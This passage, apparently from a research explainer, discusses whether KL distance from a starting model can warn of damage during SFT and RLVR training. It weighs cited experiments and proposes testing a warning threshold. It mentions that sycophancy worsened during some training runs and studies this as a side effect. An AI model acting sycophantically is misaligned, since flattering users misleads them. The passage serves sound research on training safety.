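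Within a single run, damage can also shrink while the model moves further from its starting point. In some of the SFT runs by Elcock and colleagues, behaviour such as sycophancy worsened early in training and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept drifting. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that updates that changed KL more tended to push the classifier more strongly towards forgetting how to classify clothing. This second result is closer to the evidence needed for a warning, but it comes from a very small network and one known side task.

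To establish a usable warning threshold, researchers would have to choose it from one set of RLVR runs and test it on new runs with different tasks and models, including enough harmful runs to count how many it misses. The threshold might have to differ between tasks. If Sullivan and Koller are right that unfamiliar problems push a model further from its starting language, a distance that is normal for a new puzzle could be a bad sign in routine maths training. Until someone has tested such a threshold, developers can learn more by running the safety, factual and instruction-following tests directly, and can treat a large KL as a reason to look for damage that those tests might not cover.
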